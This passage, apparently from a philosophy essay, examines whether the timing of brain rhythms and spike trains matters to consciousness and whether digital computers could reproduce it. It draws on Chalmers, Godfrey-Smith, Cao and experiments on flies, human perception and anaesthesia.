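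Their example of a neural signal was the spike rate in 2011 and the spike train in the version they published in 2013. A rate is only the number of spikes in a given period, while a train includes when each spike occurs. A neuron that fires at 0, 25, 50 and 75 ms has the same rate over 100 ms as one that fires at 0, 5, 10 and 15 ms, but a cell that detects coincidences could respond to them differently. Campero and colleagues cite Piccinini and Bahar for the claim that spike timing may be critically important in some cases, such as smell.

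A digital computer can still represent these trains. If we divide the 100 ms into 5 ms slots and write 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for one without, the trains become 10000100001000010000 and 11110000000000000000. These strings preserve the timing to within 5 ms, and shorter slots would make them more precise. This doesn't refute Piccinini and Bahar, because their claim is about the signals that neurons themselves process, and the slots are part of our description of the neurons. But it does mean that a digital computer can carry out a computation that depends on spike timing.

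Piccinini's *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* argues for a broad notion of computation that includes both digital and analog computation. On that notion, a functionalist can accept that timing is part of what neurons compute and still call the mind computational. But it doesn't follow that consciousness depends on the features that make neural computation distinctive. Campero and colleagues ask whether analog processing is necessary for consciousness in its own right or is only the brain's way of carrying out a function that a digital system could also carry out.

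### A thousand-year pause and a thousand-year clock

Campero and colleagues take two puzzles about time from a draft of Shiller (2025), *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. In the first, a computation gives rise to an experience, but someone pauses the computer halfway through and restarts it 1,000 years later. Does the experience last 1,000 years, or does the subject feel nothing in between? In the second, a computer's clock ticks only once every 1,000 years. Do the computer's experiences come and go with the ticks?

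Suppose simulating one second of a brain's activity takes 10,000 steps. The slow computer would need ten million years to simulate that second and 250,000 years to simulate one cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm.

Both puzzles combine a question about what the experience is like with a question about when it happens. The second question might have no deep answer. If two chess players stop for the night and finish their game in the morning, we can say either that the game lasted all night or that nothing happened in it overnight. Once we know when the players made their moves, there is nothing more to find out. But many people would say that there must be a fact about whether someone is feeling something at a given moment.

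Someone who thinks that only order matters has to say that neither the pause nor the slow clock changes what the experience is like. The computer goes through the same states in the same order as it would at normal speed. The subject can't notice the gap, because noticing it would require a different state. The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* makes this point about a simulated mind that runs slower than real time. If its surroundings are also simulated, the speed makes no difference from its perspective. On this view, the experience can't feel stretched or seem to flicker, but the view doesn't determine whether it continues during the pause.

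On the view that relative timing matters, slowing the clock leaves the experience unchanged as long as the inputs slow down too, because every interval lengthens by the same factor. The pause greatly lengthens one interval and leaves the others unchanged. If we measure the intervals by calendar time, their ratios change, so the experience should change too. It seems better for a functionalist to measure time by the system's own activity, so that the pause has no length, since no part of the system can respond to a gap during which every part has stopped. But this works only if the whole system stops. If only population B froze for 10 ms, its signals would reach the receiver 12.5 ms after A's instead of 2.5 ms, and the receiver would stop firing.

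Someone who thinks that absolute timing matters has to say that the slow computer lacks the experience the same computation would produce at normal speed. If consciousness required a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second, the slow computer would not be conscious at all. The pause would split the experience in two, or prevent it altogether if neither half was long enough. But it is hard to say how long a pause must be to have this effect. An ordinary digital processor already stands still between ticks, for about a nanosecond if it ticks a billion times a second. If we gradually lengthened one of these pauses to 1,000 years, and kept the inputs on hold, the system would do and report exactly the same things afterwards. So if absolute timing matters, the experience would have to change at some point, suddenly or gradually, without any change in what the system does or reports. Chalmers avoids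 this problem because he counts much faster and slower systems as having the same organization.

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) suggests when the experience happens. It ties experience to the interactions between a system's parts, which can be measured by how much a small change in one part would change another. A value that is only stored in memory is not interacting with the active computation, so it adds nothing to experience until the computer reads or overwrites it. Compared with an idealized system, a digital computer therefore "strobes" experience. The paper presents its application to hardware as conjecture. If it is right, a paused computer, which only stores values, feels nothing, and the slow computer has brief flashes of experience a thousand years apart, though the subject still couldn't notice the gaps.

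*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes a machine that takes a frozen brain apart and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. If the machine keeps processing its own output, it produces a series of motionless brains that go through the right states in the right order. Shiller's intuition is that this series is not conscious. He attributes this to the change of material, not to the lack of motion, so the intuition doesn't apply to a slow computer that keeps the same parts. It does suggest that the right order of states may not be enough for consciousness, even if duration doesn't matter.

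Pauses like these also occur in real computers. Shiller points out that the clusters of chips that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often interweave the computations for many replies, so the computation for one reply can stop while the chips work on others. If such a computation would produce consciousness on its own, it is unclear what happens when it is interwoven with others. Shiller finds it coherent that one cluster could contain many interwoven minds, and also that it could contain at most one.

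### The letter and the spirit of computational functionalism

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines by level and by strength. The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical structure that carries out the method. In the paper, level 1 covers mappings from inputs to outputs, level 2 covers algorithmic organization and level 3 covers physical implementation. Objections of degree 1, the weakest, challenge computational functionalism without ruling out conscious digital machines. Degree 2 means that a digital machine would have serious difficulty achieving the right structure, and degree 3 means that it could not achieve it.

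They place the demand for physical time at the second level and give it degree 1. The demand conflicts with the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism, because algorithms don't specify how long their steps take. But they argue that it is consistent with the spirit of the view, because we can enrich our idea of a computational process instead of giving it up.

This level suits the timing between a system's parts, such as the lag between A and B, because that timing is part of how the circuit works. It suits Ritchie and Klein's deadlines less well. They emphasize that Marr's top level includes why a system computes something as well as what it computes. A cash register adds because of what a sale requires. A landing system adds for a different purpose, which determines when the sums are due. A deadline for the output is therefore part of the problem the system solves rather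 than its method. Campero and colleagues' first level excludes such deadlines because they define it purely in terms of inputs and outputs.

Whether a timing requirement respects the spirit of functionalism depends on what "spirit" means. For Campero and colleagues, a constraint respects it if it doesn't make conscious digital machines significantly less likely. They are right by that standard, because digital computers, including the Atari, routinely meet deadlines. Shiller's 2023 paper suggests a stricter test. He describes a functional organization as a set of claims much like Chalmers's rules. We can add new terms to these claims, but the result is functionalist only if the terms still describe organization. Color terms would not, because they would make consciousness depend partly on something other than organization. A delay between two parts passes this test, since it is a relation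 between them. A requirement that the whole system run at a certain speed seems more like a requirement that it be red, unless something in the system or its surroundings responds to the speed. So relative timing respects the spirit of functionalism in both senses, while absolute timing respects it only in Campero and colleagues' sense.

The taxonomy also has other entries that involve the timing of brain activity:

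| Objection | What it includes | Level | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical time | How long computational steps take | Algorithmic | 1 |
| Analog processing | Exact spike timing, the frequency of electromagnetic fields | Algorithmic | 3 |
| Biological complexity | Godfrey-Smith's claims about oscillations | Physical | 2 |
| Electromagnetic fields | Oscillatory waves across populations of neurons | Physical | 3 |

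The claim that the timing of brain rhythms matters to consciousness could therefore be an objection of any of the three degrees. If rhythms matter because they affect when signals reach other cells, a digital machine might only need to reproduce the signal delays. If they matter because the timing varies continuously, or because consciousness depends on the electromagnetic field itself, reproducing the delays would not be enough. Campero and colleagues note that oscillations are not in themselves incompatible with computational functionalism.

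## How fine is fine enough

A functionalist can count the delay between two parts of a brain as part of its functional organization, because a delay is a relation between parts. But a brain's organization can be described at many grains, and no useful description could include all of its timing. Anyone who thinks that organization determines experience therefore needs a rule for choosing the grain.

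### Chalmers's rule

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. A grain is fine enough if it determines how the system can behave and how it would behave in various circumstances, including ones that never arise. He thinks the level of neurons probably suffices for the brain, and that a coarser level might. If other brain cells, such as glia, also play a significant role, he would include them too.

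We can apply this rule to the receiver that fires only when signals from A and B arrive within 5 ms of each other. Suppose the receiver helps a person tell that a square is red. When B's path is longer, the receiver stops firing and the person can no longer say which of two shapes is red. In this case, a description that leaves out the lag gets the person's dispositions wrong. If the receiver only counts volleys instead, the person says and does the same things whatever the lag, and the description can omit the lag.

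The rule doesn't always require a description to include the lag. A description could instead include a component with two states, "A and B match" and "A and B don't match", and still determine what the person would say. A machine could share that organization without having the lag.

Suppose that the coincidence-detecting receiver goes silent when the lag changes, but ten neighbouring cells make up for it so well that the person would never say or do anything different. The organization has changed if we describe it cell by cell, but not if we treat the eleven cells as one component, and this coarser description still determines the person's behaviour. By Chalmers's rule the coarser description is enough, so the change in the lag makes no difference to experience, even though a cell responded to it.

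It is less clear whether the rule covers speed. Someone who takes ten seconds to pull a hand out of a fire doesn't have the same dispositions, in the ordinary sense, as someone who does it at once. But Chalmers allows that an isomorph could be much slower than the original, so he must either leave durations out of dispositions or imagine that the world slows down too. Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives a reason to include durations. What counts as the same behaviour depends partly on timing, and many psychological states can perform their functions only if the system responds quickly enough and stays coordinated with its surroundings.

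The rule that a grain must determine behaviour also sets no minimum for inner detail. Describing a brain as a single part with an astronomical number of states would determine its dispositions as well as describing every neuron would. At that grain, Blockhead, the computer that looks up each response in a spreadsheet, might share the brain's organization. Chalmers avoids this by working neuron by neuron, and his thought experiments need many small parts that a surgeon could replace one at a time, but the rule itself doesn't require so fine a grain.

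### The argument from degrees

Chalmers's rule assumes that two systems either have the same behavioural dispositions or don't. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argued in 2016 that this depends on the grain at which we describe the behaviour. He returned to the argument in his 2023 talk, where timing is his simplest example. It has five steps:

1. We can describe what a system does coarsely or finely, so two systems can do the same thing at one grain and different things at another.
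2. The same is true of behaviour. Two people may both lift an arm, but one lifts it a millimetre higher or a millisecond later.
3. Systems made of different materials will do different things at some grain, both internally and in their behaviour.
4. So nothing made of other materials is a perfect functional duplicate of a brain. It can only be more or less similar.
5. So arguments that start from a perfect duplicate give us no reason to think that experience would survive a change of material.

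Chalmers accepts the first step, since he says that a system has functional organization at many levels. Godfrey-Smith thinks a robot can genuinely perceive, learn and decide in a reasonable coarse-grained sense of those words. It does these things differently from an animal, though, and he thinks the differences may matter to what, if anything, the robot experiences.

The problem for Chalmers's rule is the step about behaviour. Suppose the receiver's firing makes a person press a button, and a slightly longer lag delays the press by a millisecond. If we describe the person's dispositions to the nearest 10 ms, the delay usually won't change them, and the longer lag is irrelevant. If we describe them to the nearest tenth of a millisecond, it will. So the rule tells us how finely to describe the brain only if we already know how finely to describe behaviour.

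In the talk, Godfrey-Smith asks how closely a perfect duplicate would have to match the original's timing, and answers that the question is ill-posed. He quotes Chalmers's later book *Reality+*, where Chalmers says that a simulation of a brain will include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith replies that an extra millisecond is a difference, though a tiny one. He thinks that if the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is different too.

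However, sameness at a chosen grain can be exact. If we record spikes in 5 ms slots, two spike trains either match or they don't, and a chip could produce a train that matched a neuron's. Godfrey-Smith's fourth step is therefore true only of a duplicate that has to match at every grain. Chalmers still has a problem, because he needs a particular grain at which sameness guarantees the same experience, and a reason for choosing it.

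The last step concerns two of Chalmers's thought experiments, the one with the switch and one in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. In both, the person's functional organization is meant to stay the same, so the person can't make any new judgment such as "my experience is fading". Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would change greatly without the person being able to notice. Godfrey-Smith replies that the organization doesn't stay the same. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the way the person's brain works and the person's behaviour both change more and more. He thinks the many internal differences that cause the differences in behaviour might alter experience, but he doesn't claim that the differences in behaviour would themselves alter it.

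Chalmers could restate the argument for near duplicates. Suppose that after the last operation the person gives the same answers as before, but a few milliseconds late. If experience had disappeared along the way, the person would be almost as badly mistaken about it as an exact duplicate, which seems nearly as implausible as the original case. Godfrey-Smith could answer that a small difference in behaviour may accompany a large internal difference. They would then disagree about whether an internal difference that barely affects thought or behaviour could greatly affect experience. According to the talk, Block thinks Chalmers assumes in his argument that it couldn't. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but he considers the point about grain more basic.

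### Noise and accumulated differences

Godfrey-Smith reports in a note that Chalmers replied to the talk with an argument from his book *The Conscious Mind*. Random processes in the brain affect the outcome of each operation, which can fall anywhere within a certain band. A duplicate only has to produce an outcome within that band. Its outcome may differ from the brain's on a particular occasion, but the brain could just as well have produced it. For cognitive capacities, then, a close approximation is as good as the original.

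This reply suggests describing behaviour no more finely than the brain can reliably repeat it. We can use the same standard for timing. If B's lag varies randomly between 2 and 3 ms, a machine with a constant lag of 2.6 ms does nothing that the brain couldn't have done. But at 40 Hz, that range is a phase lag of about 29 to 43 degrees, so a machine whose phase lag drifted through all 360 degrees would be far outside it. If the rhythm matters at all, then, random variation in its timing doesn't justify leaving it out of the functional description.

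Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single operations misses how small differences add up. Suppose that B's signals pass through 20 relay cells to the receiver, and that the delay at each relay varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 ms. The surgeon replaces the relays one by one with chips that are always 0.2 ms late. Each chip's delay is well within the normal range of the cell it replaces. Ignoring the random variation, the lag after 12 replacements is 2.5 + 12 × 0.2 = 4.9 ms, and the receiver still fires. After 13 it is 5.1 ms, and the receiver stops firing.

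Random variations add up to less, because early and late signals partly cancel. If the relays vary independently, the standard deviation of the total delay across all 20 is 0.2 ms × √20, or about 0.9 ms. The 20 chips together add 4 ms, an increase the original chain would almost never show by chance.

A duplicate can fail the noise standard as a whole even if each of its parts passes. Chalmers can deal with this case by requiring the whole chain to stay within the brain's range, or by using chips that are early as often as they are late. The standard therefore has to apply to large parts of the system as well as small ones.

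Godfrey-Smith's other answer is that neurons change with use. He cites experiments in which a neuron that received the same stimulus repeatedly responded differently each time. He thinks this sensitivity to history is more than noise, because learning can build on it. The range of a neuron's possible responses therefore keeps changing, and a chip with a fixed range would stop matching it. But Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that designers can program a chip to change with use too. To copy a neuron, the chip would need extra states that record the neuron's history. Cao similarly suggests counting a unit's changes to its own state as part of its output, since they affect how it will respond in future.

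Even two exact copies of a brain would drift apart, because noise would affect them differently. It would therefore be unfair to require a duplicate to have the same history as the original, rather than one the original could have had. Godfrey-Smith regards noise and self-modification as further functional differences between living and artificial systems. That seems right for ordinary computers, but his argument doesn't rule out a machine that could stay within a brain's range of possible histories.

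The argument from degrees does show that a coarse grain isn't compulsory. To say that two systems have the same organization, one has to specify a grain, and behavioural dispositions don't determine which one. A functionalist can therefore hold that milliseconds matter. Godfrey-Smith grants that a computer of present-day design might still reproduce everything that matters much, and that the argument doesn't show that biological details are important.

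The same argument applies to any two people. Their brains differ in timing by more than a few milliseconds, and the timing in one person's brain changes between morning and evening, but nobody concludes that some of these brains lack experience. We can't tell how much a functional difference matters just from knowing that it exists, so the claim that consciousness depends on the timing of brain rhythms needs evidence about those rhythms.

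### Functions that depend on materials

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao argues that multiple realizability is much less likely than Putnam thought, because a function limits the materials that can carry it out. The usual examples of multiple realizability, such as mousetraps, have one simple purpose. Parts of a brain have many functions at once, and evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its processing of information. For example, cells use the molecule ATP to supply energy, but neurons also use it as a signal. Nitric oxide, which Godfrey-Smith discusses, diffuses through the brain and affects how synapses change. Neurons, glia and blood vessels all release and absorb it. An artificial neuron that only sent and received spikes would leave all of this out.

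Cao uses colour to show how function can limit materials even though the material itself isn't what matters. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate of the brain, even though being green wouldn't in itself prevent something from being a mind.

Cao notes that all of this is compatible with organizational invariance. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that the principle is a conditional, so it would remain true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells could have the organization of a conscious system. Chalmers agrees that if silicon couldn't do what neurons do, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. So if Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right that no computer shares the brain's organization, Chalmers's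 principle could still be true, but it would give us no reason to expect computers to be conscious. For that, we would need a principle about systems that are only similar to brains.

Timing by itself rules out few materials. An electronic circuit can delay a signal by 2.5 ms as well as a nerve fibre can. Timing becomes a more serious obstacle when the system must also reproduce a lot of other detail on schedule. Cao mentions the massive amount of computation needed to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. If the relevant organization included such interactions, a computer might perform the right steps but never keep up with a brain. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer functional properties matter in those cases.

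### Whether only brains would qualify

The more functional detail a functionalist requires for a mind, the fewer systems qualify. Cao quotes William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", and she recognizes that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards a biologically chauvinistic theory, on which only biological systems have minds. She doesn't think this turns functionalism into the identity theory. A functionalist and an identity theorist might agree, for different reasons, about which actual systems have minds. But if someone found another material that did everything neurons do, the functionalist, unlike the identity theorist, would have to accept that it could support a mind.

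A description that tracked every ion would fit only one brain for one instant, and it would miss what a human in pain and an octopus in pain have in common. So a fine-grained functionalist has to say which details matter.

Godfrey-Smith (2016) emphasized the activities of living cells, which take place in water at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At that scale, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions, and Godfrey-Smith argues that ordinary machines, including computers, work very differently.

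Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, reply that some existing machines also meet these criteria. They point to molecular machines such as Brownian computers, which use the random motion of molecules to compute. These machines resemble metabolism in scale, surroundings and randomness, and Brunet and Halina argue that an artificial intelligence could be based on them. If they are right, fine-grained functionalism excludes today's chips but not all artificial systems.

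A molecular computer might still fail Godfrey-Smith's more recent criteria, which give a role to large-scale rhythms, because being small, wet and random doesn't guarantee such rhythms. In his 2026 article, Godfrey-Smith suggests that artificial hardware could have them if the nodes of its network contained something like cell membranes, and that the hardware might not need to be fully alive. This requirement is demanding, but it doesn't restrict consciousness to brains.

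How close fine-grained functionalism comes to chauvinism depends on which details it treats as necessary for consciousness. Requiring metabolism would exclude all but a very few non-living systems, while requiring certain lags between signals could include many. Campero and colleagues make a related point about critics of the Neuron Doctrine, the view that only spikes are needed to explain cognition and consciousness. The critics' view could be an objection to digital consciousness or just a constraint on which algorithms could produce it, depending on what else they think matters.

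The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes a view on which a machine could have the broad functions of a conscious animal and still lack consciousness, because it doesn't have the fine-grained processes that consciousness requires. The post suggests Searle as an example and doesn't include Godfrey-Smith. But Godfrey-Smith is closer to the view than the post implies. In his 2016 paper, he allows that machines can perceive and learn but doubts that they have experiences like ours. Unlike Searle, he doesn't think the machine's cognition is fake.

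### Other rules for choosing a grain

Definitions of a duplicate often make the grain depend on what counts as "relevant". According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation of a brain shares only a mathematical structure with it, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. Applying this definition to a machine with artificial neurons requires knowing whether the phases of the brain's rhythms are relevant.

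The online essay *Is the mind a program?* sets two conditions on a description of the brain that a computer could simulate. It should be simple, leaving out most physical detail, and causally closed, meaning that the brain's present state, as described, is enough to predict its later states, as described, without any lower-level information. For example, a description that includes just which neurons are firing is closed only if those firings are enough to predict later ones.

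This condition can require a description to include timing. A description in 25 ms steps fails it because the steps are too long to show a drifting lag between A and B. Shorter steps can meet the condition, and we don't first need to decide how finely to describe behaviour.

But more than one description can be closed. If a brain switched between sleeping and waking on a fixed schedule, a description with just those two states would be closed, and it would be simpler than any useful alternative. We can therefore use closure to rule out a description, but not to decide which of the remaining ones matters to consciousness. There may be no single answer. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019) records that Cao doesn't believe there is a privileged description of computation in the brain.

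Another option is to describe the organization just finely enough that every difference in experience corresponds to some difference in organization. Godfrey-Smith points out that experience has coarse features, such as being in pain, and fine ones, such as being in a particular kind of pain. So different questions about experience may need different grains. The timing of a brain rhythm might affect whether a pain throbs without affecting whether there is any pain.

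We learn about other people's experiences mostly from what they say and do. If changing a rhythm leads people to describe their experience differently, it has also changed their behavioural dispositions, so Chalmers's rule would include the rhythm too. The two rules disagree only about differences in experience that would never affect what anyone said or did, and we can't use reports to find out whether such differences exist.

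Chalmers also gives a reason not to make the grain too fine. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while the neuron goes on doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, it might be changing all the time without our noticing. Chalmers rejects this because he thinks a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in experience. By the same reasoning, if the lag between A and B varies by a millisecond throughout the day and the person notices nothing, a millisecond probably makes little difference to experience. We can't infer from this what would happen if the two populations lost their phase relation altogether.

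A more practical rule extends the test that distinguished the two receivers. It includes a detail in the functional organization if changing that detail, with everything else held fixed, makes a difference. But nearly every change makes a difference to something, since even a few extra ions change a cell, so the rule must specify which effects count. If effects on behaviour count, the rule is close to Chalmers's, and if effects on experience count, it is close to matching the grain of experience. Its advantage is that researchers can sometimes apply it, by altering the timing of a person's brain rhythms and testing what happens to perception or memory.

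Even a perfect correlation between experience and some neural state in humans would not rule out conscious machines, as Saad (2024) observes in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*. The neural state might accompany a functional state in every human, and the functional state might be enough for consciousness without the neural one. Suppose that whenever researchers disrupted the synchrony between A and B, people stopped seeing a red square and instead saw a loose patch of red and a colourless square. This would be good evidence that human brains need synchrony to bind features. But the experience could have changed because of the lost synchrony or because of the lost binding. To tell which, the researchers would have to disrupt one and preserve the other.

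## What experiments show about the role of oscillation timing

To test whether timing matters, an experiment has to change when neurons fire without changing how much they fire, and then measure perception, attention or awareness. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 neurons fire one spike each, either all within 5 ms or one per millisecond over 100 ms. If a person sees a flash of light only when the spikes come together, their timing made the difference. If the person sees a flash equally often either way, only the number of spikes matters for that task.

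Experimenters need to keep the total number of spikes fixed only in the neurons they control. Downstream cells may fire more when those spikes coincide, and for a functionalist the timing matters because those cells respond to it.

The same test could apply to binding. An experimenter would keep the neural populations for red, square, green and round firing at their usual rates, shift the phase of the "red" population to match "round" instead of "square", and ask what the person saw. If synchrony binds features, the person should report a red disc. But nobody has that much control over neurons in a human brain.

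Most real experiments fall well short of this, though they can support weaker claims. Recordings alone can show that certain rhythms accompany awareness, but it takes more than recordings to show that the timing of neural activity affects how a brain processes information. Neither finding would establish that timing affects awareness, because a rhythm can accompany awareness as a by-product, and a brain processes a lot of information without awareness.

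### Attention in flies

Some of the evidence that impressed Godfrey-Smith comes from fruit flies. Van Swinderen and Greenspan (2003), in *Salience Modulates 20–30 Hz Brain Activity in Drosophila*, moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a beta-band response (20–30 Hz) and a slower wave in its brain. As Godfrey-Smith describes the results, reward changed the beta response but not the slow wave. The beta response depended on the object's shape but not on its contrast with the background, while the slow wave depended on contrast but not on shape. In a sleep-like state, the beta response shrank a great deal and the slow wave didn't. So the beta response seems to track whether an object matters to the fly, and not just whether something is moving.

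Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked*, recorded from the central complex, a part of the fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions. They showed flies objects that flickered at different rates. Activity that rises and falls at one object's rate is probably a response to that object, so the flicker serves as a tag. The technique comes from studies of human attention. *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* had already shown that a fly's response to a flicker depends on the fly's behavioural state, what it has seen before and how salient the flicker is.

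Grabowska and colleagues found that attention in flies came with stronger beta rhythms, and that these locked to the flicker of the attended object. The fly's brain generates the beta rhythm itself, and the flicker was slower, but two processes of different speeds can still be locked together. If an object flickered 5 times a second and a rhythm ran at 25 Hz, the rhythm would complete five cycles from one flash to the next. It would be locked to the object if every flash came at the same phase of the rhythm.

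The researchers then changed which object the flies attended to. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The researchers paired the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit. When both objects were in view again, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller one, and the beta rhythm locked to its flicker instead. The review *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, by Van De Poll and van Swinderen, identifies the circuit as an arousal system that uses the signalling molecule neuropeptide F. Activating it briefly increased phase-locking at 20–30 Hz and drew the flies' attention to novel objects, whether or not flies are innately attracted to them.

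This experiment manipulated the reward circuit, not the rhythm. The circuit might have changed the rhythm, which then redirected attention. It might have redirected attention, which then changed the rhythm, or it might have affected each separately. The recordings would look much the same in all three cases. Godfrey-Smith thinks the fly studies suggest that large-scale rhythms have a role in experience, but he acknowledges that changing the rhythm itself would be more convincing. Attention also differs from awareness, and a fly can't report whether it is aware of the object it attends to.

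### Seen words, visible faces and anaesthesia

Because people can report what they saw, researchers can compare stimuli that reach awareness with stimuli that don't. In *Synchronization of neural activity across cortical areas correlates with conscious perception*, Melloni and colleagues (2007) briefly showed people words with patterns before and after them, so that some words were easy to see and others were invisible. Both kinds of word produced similar local gamma rhythms, so the brain evidently responded to the invisible words too, but only the perceived words produced a short episode of gamma synchrony between distant areas. However, the participants also had to remember each word and compare it with a later one, which they could do only if they had seen it. The synchrony might have come from remembering and comparing the words.

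Two theories of consciousness make predictions about synchrony that experiments can contradict. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), supporters of both theories committed to predictions before seeing the results. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces, objects and letters, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of one group, magnetic fields in a second, and electrical activity in a third, made up of patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

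Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person sees an image. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a brief episode of synchrony between frontal areas and the visual areas that represent the image. The researchers did not find lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, although some activity there did last as long as the image. They did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what the image showed. This result fits workspace theory better, but the frontal cortex generally did not show the burst of activity that the theory's supporters predicted when an image disappeared.

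It is hard to infer much from the missing signal, because small groups of cells might have been in synchrony without the instruments detecting it. Still, if people can look at a face for a second and a half without detectable lasting synchrony between these areas, it's harder to maintain that such synchrony sustains the experience. The positive finding is also limited. All the images were visible, so the experiment didn't test whether the frontal synchrony would have been absent if a person had failed to see the face.

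Rhythms also change when consciousness fades. In deep sleep, many cells in the human cortex are active together and produce large, slow waves, so synchrony alone is no sign of awareness. Bardon and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent effects of different anesthetics on changes in phase alignment of cortical oscillations*, gave monkeys ketamine or dexmedetomidine, anaesthetics that act on different receptors. Both drugs made the phases of slow rhythms in the prefrontal cortex less aligned between areas within a hemisphere and more aligned between matching areas in opposite hemispheres. If this holds for other anaesthetics, unresponsiveness may go with a particular pattern of phase relations rather than a general loss of synchrony. But anaesthetics change a lot besides phase, so the result doesn't show that this pattern causes unresponsiveness.

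Even among alert subjects, more synchrony doesn't always mean better perception. *Sensory coding accuracy and perceptual performance are improved* compared trials that differed in how synchronized activity was within a patch of cortex. Performance was about 71% on the more synchronized trials and 73% on the less synchronized ones, whether the researchers sorted the trials using neurons that were sensitive to the stimulus or neurons that weren't. *Endogenous fluctuations in cortical state selectively enhance different modes of sensory processing* used electrodes on the surface of people's temporal lobes and found that a synchronized state went with better detection of a stimulus, and a desynchronized state with better discrimination between stimuli. "Synchronized" in these studies means that the cells of a local population fluctuate together, perhaps without any regular rhythm, so neither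 result bears directly on phase-locking between distant areas.

These findings support a loose version of the claim that rhythms accompany awareness. The timing of brain activity differs between waking, deep sleep and anaesthesia, and often between seeing and not seeing. But experiments haven't found a rhythm or degree of synchrony that is present when, and only when, a person is aware.

### Whether the rhythms are by-products

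A rhythm could track awareness closely and still contribute nothing to it. Godfrey-Smith takes this possibility seriously, although he doubts that it is the whole story. Neurons may tend to oscillate because of the kind of cells they are, and physical oscillators, such as pendulum clocks, tend to synchronize. Large-scale rhythms would then appear whether or not they were useful to the brain, and would speed up or slow down as its more important activities changed, which would account for the different rhythms of sleep, rest and concentration.

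Some evidence suggests that rhythms arise easily. When experimenters make excitatory cells in a cat's visual cortex sensitive to light and shine a constant light on them, the cells spike in a gamma rhythm. Rhythms are also widespread among animals, and occur in a simple form even in jellyfish-like animals, which have no brain and are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith replies that rhythms are also linked to sleep, anaesthesia and attention in a wide range of animals, including flies, bees and octopuses. This is a good reason to suspect that the links are not an accident of human brains, but it doesn't show which way the causation runs, since a by-product of attention would also appear wherever attention did.

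Godfrey-Smith mentions another view, on which rhythms do have a function, but they only help regulate brain activity in a general way, such as by keeping it from getting out of control. This would make even a successful intervention harder to interpret. If disrupting a rhythm made a person lose consciousness, the rhythm might be part of the basis of experience, or it might be necessary only in the way that a blood supply is.

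Fries (2005), in *A mechanism for communication through neuronal coherence*, proposes that the timing of oscillations affects which signals pass between brain areas. A population of neurons responds readily during only part of each cycle. Suppose a receiving area oscillates at 40 Hz and is responsive for 10 ms of every 25. Two areas, P and Q, send it equally strong signals. P's arrive in the middle of the responsive period. Q's arrive half a cycle (12.5 ms) later, when the receiving cells are hard to excite, and have little effect. If the receiving area's rhythm shifted by half a cycle, Q's signals would get through instead of P's. A brain could therefore change which signals it acted on, as it must when attention shifts, without changing its wiring or the strength of any signal.

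Womelsdorf and colleagues (2007), in *Modulation of neuronal interactions through neuronal synchronization*, recorded from visual cortex and found that the influence groups of neurons had on each other depended on the phase relation between their rhythms. Favourable phase relations preceded the stronger interactions by a few milliseconds, as one would expect if phase helped to cause them.

However, synchrony between areas can also result from communication. Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity and oscillatory power* that when one area sends rhythmic signals to another, the signals produce a rhythmic voltage where they arrive. An electrode in the receiving area picks up this voltage, so the two areas look phase-locked even if the receiving cells' spikes don't follow the rhythm. Attention could increase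 the apparent locking just by making the sender's rhythm stronger. On this account, phase-locking between voltages is weak evidence that the receiving cells use the phase.

Recording spikes as well as voltages helps with this problem. Popov and Szyszka found a spontaneous rhythm of about 18 Hz in the honeybee brain that resembles the human alpha rhythm and weakens when a stimulus appears. Neurons were more likely to spike at certain phases of this rhythm, and the strength of the faster gamma activity also varied with its phase. But Popov and Szyszka recorded the rhythm without altering it, so some other process could have driven both the rhythm and the activity linked to it. They propose the bee as a model because researchers have yet to show how alpha rhythms affect human cognition.

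### Stimulating the brain through the scalp

A weak alternating current applied to the scalp can alter a healthy person's brain rhythms. Godfrey-Smith cites work in which using this method to make a slow rhythm more synchronous improved performance on memory tasks.

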